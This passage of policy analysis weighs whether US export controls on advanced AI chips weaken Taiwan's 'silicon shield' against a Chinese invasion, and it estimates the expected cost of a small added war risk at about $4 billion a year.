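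The most direct link between chip controls and war is Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Many people think China is less likely to invade because doing so would cut off its own chip supply. Lawfare suggests that American controls could weaken this "silicon shield", since China has less to lose if it already can't buy the best chips. War on the Rocks argues that the deterrent is the whole international production network behind TSMC, which China would find very hard to bypass. China can still buy ordinary chips from Taiwan, so the controls have removed only part of the deterrent. But even a small increase in the risk of war over Taiwan could outweigh the other costs of the controls. Suppose such a war cost Americans 10% of a year's consumption, or about $2 trillion. An extra 0.2 percentage points of risk each year would then have an expected cost of $4 billion, as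 much as withholding the 2 million chips when American buyers are waiting.
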